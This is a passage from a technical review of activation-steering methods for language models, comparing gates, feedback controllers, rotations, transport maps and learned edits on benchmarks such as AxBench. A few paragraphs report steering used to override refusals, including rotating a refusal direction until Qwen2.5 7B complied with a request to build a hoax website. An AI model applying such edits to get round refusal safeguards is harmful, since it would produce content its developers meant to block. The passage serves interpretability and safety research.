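With a = 600, ω = 1 and k = 3, the strength is 600 for the first token, 75 for the second and 22 for the third, and it drops below 1 by the ninth. Constant steering with a feature for reasoning could make Gemma 2 repeat "Since Since Since", while fading steering produced worked solutions. Xie also rescaled each steered activation to its original length. A steering vector of length 600 is far longer than a typical activation in these layers, so adding it nearly replaces the first token's activation with the feature. This may be why Xie found that the steering acted much like adding a word to the end of the prompt.

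Zhu and Zhu compared short steering with linear and exponential fading in OLMo 3 7B. Fading gave more control in several tests but didn't consistently improve both control and accuracy. Their exponential schedule was slow, with 37% of the starting strength left after 128 tokens, so its results are weak evidence about a fade as fast as Xie's.

### Spending a budget of steered tokens

The tokens that need steering aren't necessarily the first ones. Eshraghi, Gondara and colleagues (2026), in *Right Token, Right Time*, fix the share of tokens that a method may steer, its budget, and ask which tokens it should choose. The edit is

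h → h + m·a·v

where m is 1 for a chosen token and 0 for the rest. All methods use the same v and a, so they differ only in their choice of tokens. The gates in the previous section had no such budget, which makes it hard to tell whether one chose better tokens or simply steered more of them.

Let u be v when the aim is to add a behaviour and −v when the aim is to remove it. The first gate, Contrastive Feature Projection (CFP), steers a token if

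h · u ≤ τ

The gate selects the tokens least aligned with the target, and the researchers tune τ on separate text until the gate selects the intended share of tokens. In the politeness example, if that share were one token in three, the gate would select token A.

CFP can't distinguish one badly aligned word from a reply that has been drifting for a while. The second gate, Closed-Loop Adaptive Bernoulli Steering (CLABS), adds a memory:

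score = (h · u − μ) / σ

error = target score − score

memory = (1 − β) × previous memory + β × error

chance of steering = p₀ + κ₁ × error + κ₂ × memory

Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of h · u on calibration text, and p₀ is a constant tuned to meet the budget. The chance can't go below 0 or above 1. With β = 0.2, the value used in the experiments, three misses in a row build up the memory more than a single miss does:

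| Token | Error, three misses | Memory | Error, one miss | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.20 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.36 | 1 | 0.20 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.49 | 0 | 0.16 |

The memory has a fairly small effect on whether CLABS steers. The experiments used κ₁ = 1.0 and κ₂ = 0.2, so at the third miss the current error adds 1.0 to the chance of steering and the memory adds only about 0.10. CLABS is therefore closer to a randomised version of CFP than one would expect from its description.

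### What the choice of tokens achieves

Eshraghi and colleagues tested both gates on versions of Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B without chat training. They steered the models at one middle layer, away from toxicity and towards fear or sadness. Each vector combined the ten SAE features that were most overactive in examples of the behaviour.

Among the methods with a budget, the two gates had the largest effect for both models and all three behaviours. At the smallest budgets, they changed behaviour two to three times as much as steering random tokens or using gates that steer where the model is uncertain. The gap narrowed as the budget grew, because the methods steer mostly the same tokens when nearly every token is steered. CLABS reached 89% to 92% of the effect of full steering on the two emotions when it steered about half of the tokens.

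To isolate the memory, the researchers removed parts of CLABS and reduced toxicity in Gemma with half of the tokens steered:

| Choice of tokens | Reduction in toxicity score | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | – | 8.4 |
| Random | 0.12 | 9.8 |
| Memory only | 0.15 | 9.0 |
| Current error only | 0.21 | 8.9 |
| Both | 0.24 | 8.6 |

Choosing tokens well had twice the effect of choosing them at random. Most of that gain came from the current error. The memory added 0.03, not much more than the typical variation of 0.02 between the three runs.

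Quality on ordinary instructions differed more clearly. These are Gemma's results, again with half of the tokens steered. The preference column shows how often GPT-5 mini preferred the steered reply to the unsteered one:

| Tokens steered | Perplexity, less toxic | Preferred, less toxic | Perplexity, fear | Preferred, fear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23.0 | – | 23.0 | – |
| All | 41.2 | 43.2% | 48.6 | 38.4% |
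| Random half | 30.2 | 50.1% | 33.1 | 40.7% |
| Half chosen by CFP | 24.5 | 57.1% | 27.1 | 46.9% |
| Half chosen by CLABS | 23.9 | 56.2% | 25.4 | 44.6% |

CLABS kept the text slightly more fluent, but the judge slightly preferred CFP. Steering towards fear made replies worse with either gate, because a frightened answer to an ordinary question is unhelpful whichever tokens the gate selects. At a budget of 80%, the judge preferred the steered replies only 41% to 42% of the time.

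The researchers also modified fixed addition by restoring the activation's length after each push and keeping its projection on v between 0 and 40. Gemma's push against toxicity was −35, so any token with a projection below 35 ended at exactly 0. In practice, this mostly removed the direction. All the gates used the same corrections, so the comparison between them is still fair, but the benefit might be different without these corrections.

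### What the stability theorem covers

A controller that reacts to its own effects can overshoot and oscillate. Eshraghi and colleagues rule this out for a simplified model in which steering has a linear effect on the next token's score:

next score = φ × score + (1 − φ) × b + g × m + noise

φ measures how much of a score carries over to the next token, b is the score that unsteered text settles at, and g is the effect of steering one token. The controller is stable if

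0 ≤ φ − gκ₁ < 1

0 ≤ gκ₂ < (2 − β)(1 + φ − gκ₁) / β

The average error then settles at a constant value, and the variation around it stays bounded. The first condition prevents the controller from overcorrecting a single error, and the second limits the influence of the memory. For a fixed p₀, the memory reduces the remaining error but never removes it. With the gains from the experiments and invented values of φ = 0.5 and g = 0.3, the reduction is about 7%.

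The theorem applies only while the chance of steering stays strictly between 0 and 1. With κ₁ = 1.0, changing the score by one standard deviation is enough to move that chance from one end of the range to the other. If the scores follow a bell curve with the spread found in calibration, at most about 38% of tokens can have a chance strictly between 0 and 1, so the real controller probably doesn't meet the theorem's assumptions most of the time.

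The linear model also cannot explain why the gates beat random choice. If every steered token adds the same g, any way of distributing the same budget gives the same average score, as the researchers acknowledge. The advantage must therefore come from differences in how tokens respond. Normalisation is one likely reason for these differences, since the same push raised token A's politeness share by 0.30 but token C's by only 0.18.

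### Going back and regenerating

Both gates affect only later tokens, so a bad phrase that has already been generated stays in the reply. Eshraghi and colleagues describe a 2025 method called FASB, which uses the model's activations during a reply to determine whether to steer and how strongly. If the activations indicate that steering is needed, FASB discards some of the latest tokens and generates them again with steering on.

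Going back to discard tokens requires extra generation. If the model goes back three times during a 200-token reply and discards ten tokens each time, it generates 230 tokens, or 15% more. An application also can't show words as soon as they are generated unless it sometimes retracts them. CFP needs only one dot product per token, about a millionth of the computation needed to run the model.

### Feedback from layer to layer

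Edits at several layers can accumulate in a similar way. Suppose polite and neutral text differ by 4 along v at layer 10 and by 5 at layer 11. Adding 4 at layer 10 and 5 at layer 11 could raise the projection at layer 11 by 9 when only 5 was needed. Remeasuring the gap at layer 11 with the first edit in place might show that only 1 is missing, and would also show whether layer 11 had undone part of that edit.

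Nguyen, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller*, build on this idea with PID Steering, named after the proportional, integral and derivative terms of a standard industrial controller. Let r_k be the average activation for the desired behaviour minus the average for the undesired one at layer k, measured with the earlier edits in place. The vector added at layer k is

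u_k = K_p · r_k + K_i · (r_0 + … + r_(k−1)) + K_d · (r_k − r_(k−1))

The first term corrects the current gap. The second adds up earlier gaps, so it keeps pushing against a gap that persists from layer to layer. The third weakens the push when the gap is closing quickly. For example, if the gaps along one direction are 4, 2 and 1 at successive layers, and the three gains are 1, 0.1 and 0.05, the push at the third layer is 1 × 1 + 0.1 × (4 + 2) + 0.05 × (1 − 2) = 1.55.

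PID Steering uses this feedback only to build the vectors, and computes it from averages over training examples. Every later input gets the same vectors, so PID Steering with addition still adds a fixed vector at each layer, though the vector differs between layers. Unlike CLABS, it can't react to a particular prompt.

The toxicity results separate the benefit of remeasuring from that of the two extra terms:

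| Method | Toxic replies, Gemma 2 2B | Toxic replies, Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 13.4% | 15.0% |
| Gaps measured without earlier edits | 5.2% | 6.6% |
| Gaps remeasured after each edit | 3.2% | 5.1% |
| Remeasured, with all three terms | 2.9% | 4.4% |

In both models, most of the improvement over the simpler vectors came from remeasuring. The extra terms added a smaller gain, about as large as the variation between runs, though scores from a second judge model gave the same ranking with less variation. MMLU scores fell by about one to two points with all three steering methods. Nguyen and colleagues also used the controller to override refusals, and in most of the models it beat ordinary difference-in-means vectors by about two points.

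None of these comparisons shows whether steering at many layers is better than steering at one. The activation cap for the assistant role worked only when applied across several layers, but in another study, additions at 16 layers quickly made the output incoherent. A fair test must tune the strength separately for each set of layers and account for how activations grow with depth.

### Steering selected attention heads

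Izawa and colleagues narrow the edit to part of one layer. They tracked the difference-in-means vector for each persona through the model and found that its direction changed sharply at one attention step, at layer 20 in Qwen2.5 7B and layer 14 in Llama 3.1 8B. They scored each attention head in that step by the dot product between its contribution to the persona and the whole step's contribution. The same three heads scored highest for all six personas.

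Switching off the high-scoring heads in Qwen sharply reduced the personas set by a system prompt, while coherence and MMLU scores stayed stable. The researchers compared steering sites by the average trait score each could reach while coherence stayed at 80 or more out of 100. Steering the three heads was best in 11 of 12 tests in Qwen and 9 of 12 in Llama. For adding humour to Qwen's replies, steering the heads scored 60.7, and steering the residual stream at the end of the layer scored 17.8.

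In the three exceptions, steering the residual stream just after attention worked better. All three involved making Llama more evil, sycophantic or prone to hallucination. When the researchers amplified harmful traits like these, steering the residual stream also sometimes did less damage to MMLU scores and instruction following.

In these models, steering attention heads differs from steering the residual stream mostly in the direction of the added vector, though Izawa and colleagues present the difference as one of location. A constant added to a head's output passes through a fixed matrix and reaches the residual stream as another constant, so adding the right vector to the residual stream just after the attention step would give the same result. Steering the heads probably helps because their vector leaves out what earlier layers and other heads contributed to the difference in means.

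The search may be harder in bigger models. In Gemma 3 12B and Qwen3 30B, the researchers found such heads in several layers instead of one.

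## What do rotations, distribution maps and learned edits offer?

Nearly all the edits so far move an activation along one fixed direction, and differ only in when and how far they move it. Other edits rotate the activation towards v, or transform the activations for ordinary text so that their distribution resembles that of activations for polite text. An edit can also use a trained function to compute the new activation from the old one. These alternatives usually need more data than computing a difference in means does, and it is often harder to tell what they have changed.

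### Turning an activation towards the feature

Later layers rescale every activation, so they respond to its share along v, which is the cosine of the angle between h and v. A rotation sets that angle directly and leaves the length alone. If n is a vector of length 1 pointing the same way as the remainder r, turning h to an angle θ from v gives

h → |h| × (cos θ · v + sin θ · n)

The cosine of 60° is 0.5, so turning tokens A, B and C to 60° gives each of them a projection of 10:

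| Token | Angle before | Projection before | Projection after | Length of r before | Length of r after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 102° | −4 | 10 | 19.6 | 17.3 |
| B | 84° | 2 | 10 | 19.9 | 17.3 |
| C | 60° | 10 | 10 | 17.3 | 17.3 |

All three activations still have length 20. Setting the projection to 10 would have lengthened A and B to about 22 and given them shares of about 0.45. The difference is much larger when lengths vary. For the earlier pair of tokens with lengths of 100 and 5, setting the projection to 8 gave shares of 0.08 and 0.85, whereas rotating both to 60° gives each a share of 0.5. However, rotation shrinks r, which addition leaves unchanged.

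Vu and Nguyen (2025), in *Angular Steering*, rotate within a fixed plane instead. The plane through h and v is different for every token, and they argue that it may contain other strong features. Their plane has two axes at right angles. The first, b₁, is a difference-in-means direction for refusal. To find the second, b₂, they compute such a direction at every layer and take the main way in which these directions vary. The edit turns only the part of h that lies in this plane, written h_P:

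h → h − h_P + |h_P| × (cos θ · b₁ + sin θ · b₂)

This is a weaker edit than turning the whole activation, because the new projection can't exceed the length of h_P. Suppose b₁ is the politeness direction and all three tokens have a projection of 3 on b₂. Then h_P has a length of 5.0 for A, 3.6 for B and 10.4 for C. Turning it to 60° gives projections of 2.5, 1.8 and 5.2, so token C loses about half of its politeness. Vu and Nguyen apply the edit after every normalisation step in the model, so small changes can add up.

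In one experiment, researchers built a refusal direction from 416 harmful and 512 harmless instructions, then steered six models with 3 to 14 billion parameters around a full circle in steps of 10°. The models went from refusing harmful requests to complying and back to refusing. When asked to create a hoax website, Qwen2.5 7B refused at 20°, complied at 200°, and at 300° offered a website about spotting misinformation instead. Rotating in a random plane had little or no effect on refusal in five of the six models.

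Accuracy stayed mostly steady on six benchmarks, although Qwen2.5 3B did worse between 160° and 280°. Each benchmark had only 100 questions, so a loss of a few points would be hard to detect. When Vu and Nguyen rotated every activation, both 3B models often wrote incoherent text over a wide range of angles. An adaptive version kept the text more coherent by rotating only activations with a positive projection on b₁. That rule suits removing a behaviour better than adding one, since it would skip token A in the politeness example. Vu and Nguyen also acknowledge that their heuristic for choosing the plane may not work equally well for other behaviours.

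### Does keeping the length fixed help?

Aparin and Gaintseva compared six edits that use the same vector, built from 256 pairs of examples:

| Edit | Keeps the length | Gives every token the same share |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed addition | No | No |
| Fixed addition, then restoring the length | Yes | No |
| Adding as much of v as each token needs | No | Yes |
| Rotation to a target angle | Yes | Yes |
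| Rotation by a fixed angle | Yes | No |
| Rotation to a target angle, then rescaling | No | Yes |

They steered seven models with 1 to 70 billion parameters and set each edit to reach the same share, either for every token or on average. At high shares, rotating to a target angle raised perplexity and lowered MMLU accuracy much more than adding enough of v to reach the same angle, even though they had found with probes that truthfulness, sentiment and toxicity lie mainly in an activation's direction, which seems to favour rotation. For a token that starts at right angles to v, reaching a share of 0.7 by addition makes the activation 40% longer, while rotation keeps the length the same and shrinks r by 29%.

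Lengthening the rotated activations by 20% reduced perplexity by a factor of about 1.8 at a share of 0.7, while changing the steered behaviour by at most about 2.5 percentage points. This was the largest increase tested, so a larger one might work better.

Aparin and Gaintseva suggest that a strongly steered activation has too little room for other information if its length is held fixed. But normalisation removes any extra length before the next layer uses the activation, so any benefit must come from the residual stream, where the direction of a longer activation is harder to change. It is also unclear why restoring the length did so much damage here when it made little difference for fixed addition.

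### Moving one distribution onto another

A difference in means captures how far apart two groups of activations are, but ignores how spread out each group is. Suppose projections on v average 2 in ordinary text, with a standard deviation of 4, and average 10 in polite text, with a standard deviation of 2. A map that matches both the average and the spread is

p′ = 10 + (2 / 4) × (p − 2)

| Token | Projection before | After adding 8 | After the map |
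|---|---|---|---|
| A | −4 | 4 | 7 |
| B | 2 | 10 | 10 |
| C | 10 | 18 | 14 |

Adding 8 puts C four standard deviations above the polite average, where polite text rarely falls. The map puts C two above, because C started two above the ordinary average. But C already had the average projection of polite text, and the map moves it anyway because it treats every token as ordinary text. A distribution map therefore still needs a gate if some of the text already has the trait.

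For whole activations, let m₁ and m₂ be the averages without and with the trait, and Σ₁ and Σ₂ the covariance matrices. The corresponding map is

h → m₂ + M·(h − m₁)

M = Σ₁^(−½) · (Σ₁^(½) · Σ₂ · Σ₁^(½))^(½) · Σ₁^(−½)

The matrix M rescales and mixes the entries so that the first group varies in the same way as the second. If both groups follow bell curves, this is the optimal transport map, which turns one distribution into the other with the least average squared movement. *Concept Heterogeneity-aware Representation Steering* (2026) notes that when the covariances are equal, meaning the groups have the same spread and correlations, the map reduces to adding the fixed vector m₂ − m₁.

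An *affine* edit multiplies h by a fixed matrix and adds a fixed vector. *Representation Surgery* (2024) derives affine edits for two goals. The first edit matches the two groups' averages with the smallest average squared change, which is enough to stop every linear classifier from telling the groups apart. A nonlinear classifier may still distinguish them, so the second edit also matches their covariances.

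The full map is hard to estimate. A covariance matrix for 4,096 entries contains about 8.4 million different numbers, far too many to pin down with a few hundred examples. Rodríguez, Blaas and colleagues (2024), in *Controlling Language and Diffusion Models by Transporting Activations*, avoid this by mapping each entry separately. Their method, Linear-AcT, sorts an entry's values within each group, pairs the smallest with the smallest and so on, and fits a straight line through the pairs:

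x → ωx + β

ω = Σ (aᵢ − m_a)(bᵢ − m_b) / Σ (aᵢ − m_a)²

β = m_b − ω·m_a

Here aᵢ and bᵢ are the sorted values without and with the trait, and m_a and m_b are their averages. (The paper's formula for ω has the b values in the denominator, which doesn't give the best-fitting line.) A strength λ between 0 and 1 blends the original value with the mapped one. The researchers fit the layers in order, with the edits to earlier layers in place.

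They compared the map with a mean shift, which is the same method with ω fixed at 1, and with adding the direction of a linear probe:

| Method | Toxic text, Gemma 2 2B | Toxic text, Llama 3 8B | TruthfulQA, Gemma 2 2B | TruthfulQA, Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 4.17% | 5.80% | 21.1% | 25.5% |
| Probe direction | 0.74% | 1.60% | 24.5% | 30.1% |
| Mean shift | 0.54% | 1.38% | 25.1% | 32.9% |
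| Linear-AcT | 0.56% | 1.35% | 26.0% | 33.2% |

The map did only slightly better than the mean shift, so matching the spread added little on these tasks. The map lowered MMLU accuracy by 0.6 to 1.8 points, slightly more than the shift did.

The map's advantage is that its strength is easier to choose. When Rodríguez and colleagues used it to bring seven concepts into Gemma's text, the concepts appeared most often at a strength (λ) of about 1, in a median of 87% of sentences. The mean shift worked best at about 2.5 and the probe direction at about 5, and the probe direction's best strength also varied between tasks.

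*LinEAS* (2025) trains the maps for all layers together, because maps fitted one layer at a time may not work well in combination. This requires optimisation instead of a formula, but 32 examples are enough, according to *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (2026). *MidSteer* (2026) derives an affine map to replace one concept with another while changing everything else as little as possible.

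### Learned low-rank edits

A difference in means never tests whether the edit produces the desired text. Representation fine-tuning, which *ReFT* (2024) introduced, learns the edit from example outputs while the model's weights stay frozen. *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* gives the formulas for the two main versions, LoReFT and DiReFT. With a single direction, they are

LoReFT: h → h + (w·h + b − u·h)·u

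DiReFT: h → h + (w·h + b)·v

In LoReFT, u has length 1, and the term −u·h cancels the old projection on u. The new projection is therefore w·h + b, a learned weighted sum of the whole activation. Several earlier edits are special cases with u = v:

- fixed addition has w = v and b = a
- setting the projection to 8 has w = 0 and b = 8
- doubling it has w = 2v and b = 0
- the one-dimensional distribution map has w = 0.5v and b = 9

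DiReFT has the same form as the learned strength in the multilingual experiments, except that training also chooses v.

Both methods usually edit several directions at once, and both are affine however many they use. With four directions and 4,096 entries per activation, LoReFT learns about 32,800 numbers for one layer, compared with about 4,100 for a steering vector.

*On representation steering* estimates that eight directions use about 0.39% extra memory in a typical 7-billion-parameter model, compared with 0.02% for one vector. Because ReFT edits only the prompt's tokens, it adds essentially no computation for each new token.

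AxBench gives each method one score from 0 to 2 for how well its replies express the concept, read fluently and answer the question. In the results collected in *Beyond Steering Vector* (Jin, Deng and colleagues, 2026), LoReFT scored 0.722 for Gemma 2 2B, close to prompting at 0.731 and far above the difference in means at 0.178. Transport maps at the same layer scored only 0.144. For Gemma 2 9B, LoReFT scored 0.777 and prompting 1.075.

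This gain over a difference in means makes the edit harder to interpret. Training chooses u and w to make the example replies likely, and neither has to represent the concept. The edit could, for instance, make the model repeat phrases that the examples share.

### Following a classifier or stored examples

Oozeer, Marks and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Linear Steering*, use a classifier to compute the push for each activation. Their method, K-Steering, trains one small network to recognise several traits. It then moves the activation in the direction that improves the network's scores fastest:

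h → h − α·∇L(h)

L = (average score of unwanted traits) − (average score of wanted traits)

∇L(h) is the gradient, the direction in which L rises fastest. The classifier is nonlinear, but each unit in its two hidden layers outputs either zero or a weighted sum of its inputs. The gradient is therefore constant within any region of activation space where the same units are active. A single step adds one of many fixed vectors, depending on which region h is in. Over several steps, the activation can cross into other regions, and its path bends.

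The training data were questions that a model can answer in six conversational tones or ten debating styles. Adding a new trait requires new labelled examples and a retrained classifier. *ORBIT* (2026) is designed to avoid this by controlling several traits with rotations that need no training.

To measure success, Oozeer and colleagues used a second classifier of the same design, applied to activations at the last layer. For a single tone in OLMo 2 7B, K-Steering raised the tone's estimated probability by 0.37, compared with 0.11 for difference-in-means vectors. But two classifiers of the same design may share mistakes, so an edit that follows one classifier's gradient could raise the other's score without changing the text much.

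K-Steering did better in 10 of 15 comparisons when a model judged the replies, even though the researchers had chosen the trait combinations where the classifier measured the largest differences. When they steered all layers at once, neither method was clearly better. In the multilingual comparison, gradient-based steering scored slightly below constant-strength addition.

More steps helped when each step was small, but large steps quickly made the text incoherent. Computation also grows with the number of steps. With K-Steering, two models' accuracy on 171 MMLU questions matched their unsteered scores to three decimal places. The method may have been harmless, or it may have had little effect on those questions.

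Stored examples can also determine the push. COBRAS, the method that Dalili and colleagues combined with a gate for unfamiliar prompts, computes

push = (weighted average of arrows towards desired examples) − (weighted average of arrows towards undesired examples)

Nearby examples tend to affect the push most, so the push depends on the activation's position. COBRAS also weakens the push when the activation already points towards the desired behaviour. *Kernelized Activation Steering* (Abdullaev, Pham and colleagues, 2026) likewise bases the edit on an activation's position relative to two sets of examples. Its method matched or beat existing methods at overriding refusals and controlling image style. Such an edit can be traced to particular examples, but the program has to store those examples and compare them with each activation it steers.

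### Following a curve

If ordinary activations lie along a curve, a straight push can leave it. *Beyond the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026), which steers image generators, gives a simple formula for following the curve instead:

h → h + c(z + a) − c(z)

Here z is the position on the curve that a trained encoder assigns to h, and c(z) is the point at that position. The same a gives different pushes at different positions, but if the curve is a straight line, c(z) = c₀ + z·w, so the push is always a·w, which is fixed addition.

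The clearest example is in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, where Llama 3.1 8B answered questions such as which day comes four days after Monday. The average activations for the seven answers formed a loop, and the researchers fitted a smooth curve through them. Moving the activations along this curve from Monday to Thursday made Tuesday and then Wednesday the most likely answer on the way. When the activations moved in a straight line instead, probability jumped between days that aren't neighbours, and sometimes an unrelated token became more likely than any day.

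On a perfect circle with seven evenly spaced days, the midpoint of the straight line from Monday to Thursday is only 0.22 of a radius from the centre, so it isn't close to any day. Following the circle instead helps at intermediate strengths, but both paths end at the same point, so someone who only wants the answer to be Thursday could go there directly.

*The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) reports a similar problem when steering a model's predictions from a bell curve centred on 300 to one centred on 700. Steering along a straight path made the predictions much too spread out by the time their centre reached 500. Following the curved path kept the spread close to its original value of 100.

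Both examples involve concepts with known, ordered values. For politeness or honesty, nobody has a list of points to connect. *Riemannian-Manifold Steering* (2026) learns the curved surface from activations without labels, and Raval, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Curveball Steering*, find curved paths for behavioural traits. Raval and colleagues convert each activation into a smaller set of coordinates φ(h), based on products of up to three of its entries, and steer in a straight line there:

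h → φ⁻¹( φ(h) + a·z ) + [ h − φ⁻¹( φ(h) ) ]

In the new coordinates, the vector z points from the average without the trait to the average with it. The term in square brackets restores whatever the conversion lost. There is no exact way to convert back, so φ⁻¹ is an approximation. The method also uses 8,000 to 10,000 generated conversations per trait.

The curved edit had mixed results against straight-line steering, though Raval and colleagues describe the improvement as consistent. In Llama 3.2 1B and Phi 3.5 Mini, the curved edit did better in seven of eight multiple-choice comparisons. For open-ended replies, it did better in three, tied in one and did worse in four. In Llama, it raised rudeness by 26 points out of 100, while the straight edit raised it by 86. Straight-line steering moved Phi's multiple-choice answers by less than 3 points on every behaviour, so that baseline may have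 been poorly tuned.

Their evidence that activation space is curved is also weaker than it looks. They divide the distance along a learned surface by the straight-line distance between the same points in the learned coordinates, and treat ratios far from 1 as a sign of curvature. But coordinates that stretch every distance by a factor of three would give a ratio of 3 even on a flat surface.

Jin and colleagues let a network learn the path. Their method, FLAS, takes several steps, each depending on the current activation and a written description of the concept:

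h_(k+1) = h_k + (T / N) × s(h_k, kT/N, description)

The function s is a trained network, N is the number of steps (normally three), and T sets the strength. The network also reads the activations of earlier tokens. It learned from replies that showed about 16,000 concepts, without needing contrasting replies.

On AxBench concepts it had never seen, FLAS scored 1.015 for Gemma 2 2B, compared with 0.762 for prompting. For Gemma 2 9B, its lead was small, at 1.113 to 1.091. With a single step, FLAS scored 0.837 for the 2B model, still above prompting. Using several steps therefore helped, but the comparison doesn't isolate the value of a curved path, since even a single step varies with the activation and the description.

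The FLAS network has 97.6 million parameters for the 2B model and 255 million for the 9B model. It needed somewhere between 1,900 and 5,500 training concepts to outperform prompting. FLAS is more like a small, instruction-following second model than a steering vector, and it has no single direction to inspect.

### Correcting the activation afterwards

Another option is to add v as usual and repair the activation afterwards, as Luo and colleagues did with their noise-removing network. A number t sets how much noise they mix in first:

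noisy activation = (1 − t) × steered activation + t × noise

The method rescales the activation's entries to a standard range, then uses t = 0.5. The network then removes the noise over about 20 small steps. More noise lets the network make the activation look more ordinary, but also removes more of the original information.

The correction improved steering with both persona vectors and SAE features. It helped most when the added vector was at least as long as the average activation, which fits the typical-region hypothesis. Networks trained with more computation gave better results.

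Luo and colleagues' correcting network for the 8-billion-parameter Llama has 3.4 billion parameters, and running it about 20 times for every token would take roughly eight times as much computation as Llama itself. Even without steering, applying the network slightly raises Llama's prediction error on ordinary text. The network handles each token on its own and receives only the noisy activation, so it can lose details that depend on the context. Its changes also come without an explanation, so someone who knows exactly which vector was added still can't say what the final edit did.

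### Which of these edits are nonlinear?

Papers often use "nonlinear" loosely. Jin and colleagues, for example, count affine transport maps among nonlinear methods. One can test whether an edit is affine by applying it to two activations and their midpoint. An affine edit sends the midpoint to the midpoint of the two results. A floor at 6, which raises any lower projection to 6, fails this test. It sends projections of −4 and 10 to 6 and 10, whose midpoint is 8, but sends the original midpoint, 3, to 6.

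| Edit | Type |
|---|---|
| Rotation by a fixed angle in a fixed plane | Affine |
| Rotation to a target angle | Nonlinear |
| Matching averages and covariances | Affine |
| Linear-AcT on all values | Affine |
| Linear-AcT only within the range of its examples | Nonlinear |
| LoReFT and DiReFT | Affine |
| One K-Steering step | Fixed addition within each region, nonlinear overall |
| COBRAS, Curveball and FLAS | Nonlinear |
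| Correction with a generative model | Nonlinear and partly random |

Linear-AcT appears twice because Rodríguez and colleagues limit it to the range of its examples when they remove a trait such as toxicity, but not when they add a concept.

An affine edit can often be merged into a neighbouring weight matrix, as Rodríguez and colleagues do with Linear-AcT, so it adds no computation. A nonlinear edit generally needs its own code while the model runs, but it can treat separate groups of activations differently. An affine edit that leaves two activations unchanged must also leave every activation on the straight line between them unchanged, even if some of those need steering.

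## How do the methods compare in tests and in use?

Most tests of a new edit compare it with fixed addition on a few behaviours. Broad benchmarks test many methods in the same way, including prompting and fine-tuning, which most developers would otherwise use. The best known is *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025).

### How AxBench scores a reply

AxBench tests methods on two layers each of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. For each layer, it uses 500 concepts taken from the descriptions of SAE features. Each method gets 144 training examples per concept. Half are replies that include the concept, written by GPT-4o-mini, and half are ordinary replies from the model itself.

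In the test, the model answers ten everyday instructions while being steered towards the concept. GPT-4o-mini then gives each reply a 0, 1 or 2 for how well it includes the concept, how relevant it is to the instruction, and how fluent it is. The benchmark combines these with a harmonic mean:

score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/relevance + 1/fluency)

If any part is 0, the score is 0. Suppose the instruction asks for a pasta recipe and the concept is the Golden Gate Bridge. Some invented replies show why an ordinary average wouldn't work:

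| Reply | Concept | Relevance | Fluency | Ordinary average | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A normal recipe | 0 | 2 | 2 | 1.33 | 0 |
| "Bridge bridge bridge" | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.67 | 0 |
| A recipe with a passing mention of the bridge | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1.67 | 1.5 |
| A recipe for a picnic by the bridge | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

With an ordinary average, a method that did nothing would get 1.33 out of 2.

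The average scores mostly measure how often a method works at all, because a single reply can only score 0, 1, 1.2, 1.5 or 2. The difference in means averaged 0.178 in the 2B model at layer 20, so only 9% to 18% of its replies scored above zero on all three parts. Prompting averaged 0.731, which puts its range at 37% to 73%.

Wu, Arora and colleagues tried 14 steering strengths for each concept, chose the best one on five of the instructions and reported the score on the other five. They also tested how well each method detects a concept in text. They measured this by AUROC, the chance that a random text with the concept gets a higher value than a random text without it. These are averages over the four layers:

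| Method | Steering score | Detection |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.894 | 0.929 |
| LoReFT | 0.741 | – |
| Full fine-tuning (2B only) | 0.676 | – |
| LoRA | 0.615 | – |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.543 | 0.938 |
| Difference in means | 0.239 | 0.942 |
| SAE feature, chosen by its label | 0.165 | 0.695 |
| SAE feature, chosen by detection | 0.157 | 0.917 |
| Linear probe | 0.098 | 0.940 |
| Vector trained on example replies | 0.026 | 0.912 |

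For prompting, GPT-4o-mini wrote an instruction to include the concept, and the researchers put it before the user's request.

The last six rows all use fixed addition, so their scores range from 0.026 to 0.543 only because their vectors differ. ReFT-r1, introduced with the benchmark, trains its vector to detect the concept and to produce the example replies at the same time.

Good detection did not lead to good steering. The linear probe was among the best detectors but steered worse than an SAE feature chosen by its label. Choosing SAE features by how well they detect the concept greatly improved detection but made steering slightly worse. This fits the finding that many features respond to a concept without affecting the output.

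The ranking was somewhat unfair to SAEs because their labels came from an automatic process, which Wu, Arora and colleagues describe as skewed towards individual words. A feature with the wrong label fails the test even if it steers well towards something else. The task also suits prompting, because Gemma was trained to follow instructions and "mention this concept" is an easy instruction to follow.

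### Better vectors

The same group soon improved its own steering results. *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models* (Wu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) introduced RePS, which trains a vector on pairs of replies to the same instruction, one with the concept and one without. With the vector added, training increases

margin = (β / n₁) × log P(reply with the concept) − (1 / n₂) × log P(reply without it)

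Here n₁ and n₂ are the lengths of the replies. The weight β is at least 1 and is larger when the unsteered model assigns a low probability to the reply with the concept. A second term trains the opposite behaviour by removing any positive projection on the vector and rewarding the reply without the concept. Training also varies the steering strength at random so that the vector works over a range of strengths.

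The researchers gave each combination of method and training objective the same number of tuning runs, 72 for the Gemma 2 models and 168 for the larger Gemma 3 models:

| Model | Prompting | Vector, usual training | Vector, RePS | LoRA, RePS | LoReFT, RePS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.731 | 0.568 | 0.606 | 0.793 | 0.805 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 1.075 | 0.788 | 0.892 | 0.631 | 0.757 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.486 | 1.219 | 1.230 | 0.950 | 0.651 |
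| Gemma 3 27B | 1.547 | 1.228 | 1.269 | 0.982 | 0.436 |

(The Gemma 2 scores are for layer 20. The Gemma 3 tests used fewer concepts and longer replies, so scores are comparable only within a row.)

The RePS vector reached 82% to 83% of prompting's score in all four models. It came much closer to prompting than a difference in means did, but the gap was no smaller in larger models. In the three larger models, a single fixed vector also beat LoRA and LoReFT, which can make a different edit at each token. Wu, Yu and colleagues caution that more tuning might have helped those two.

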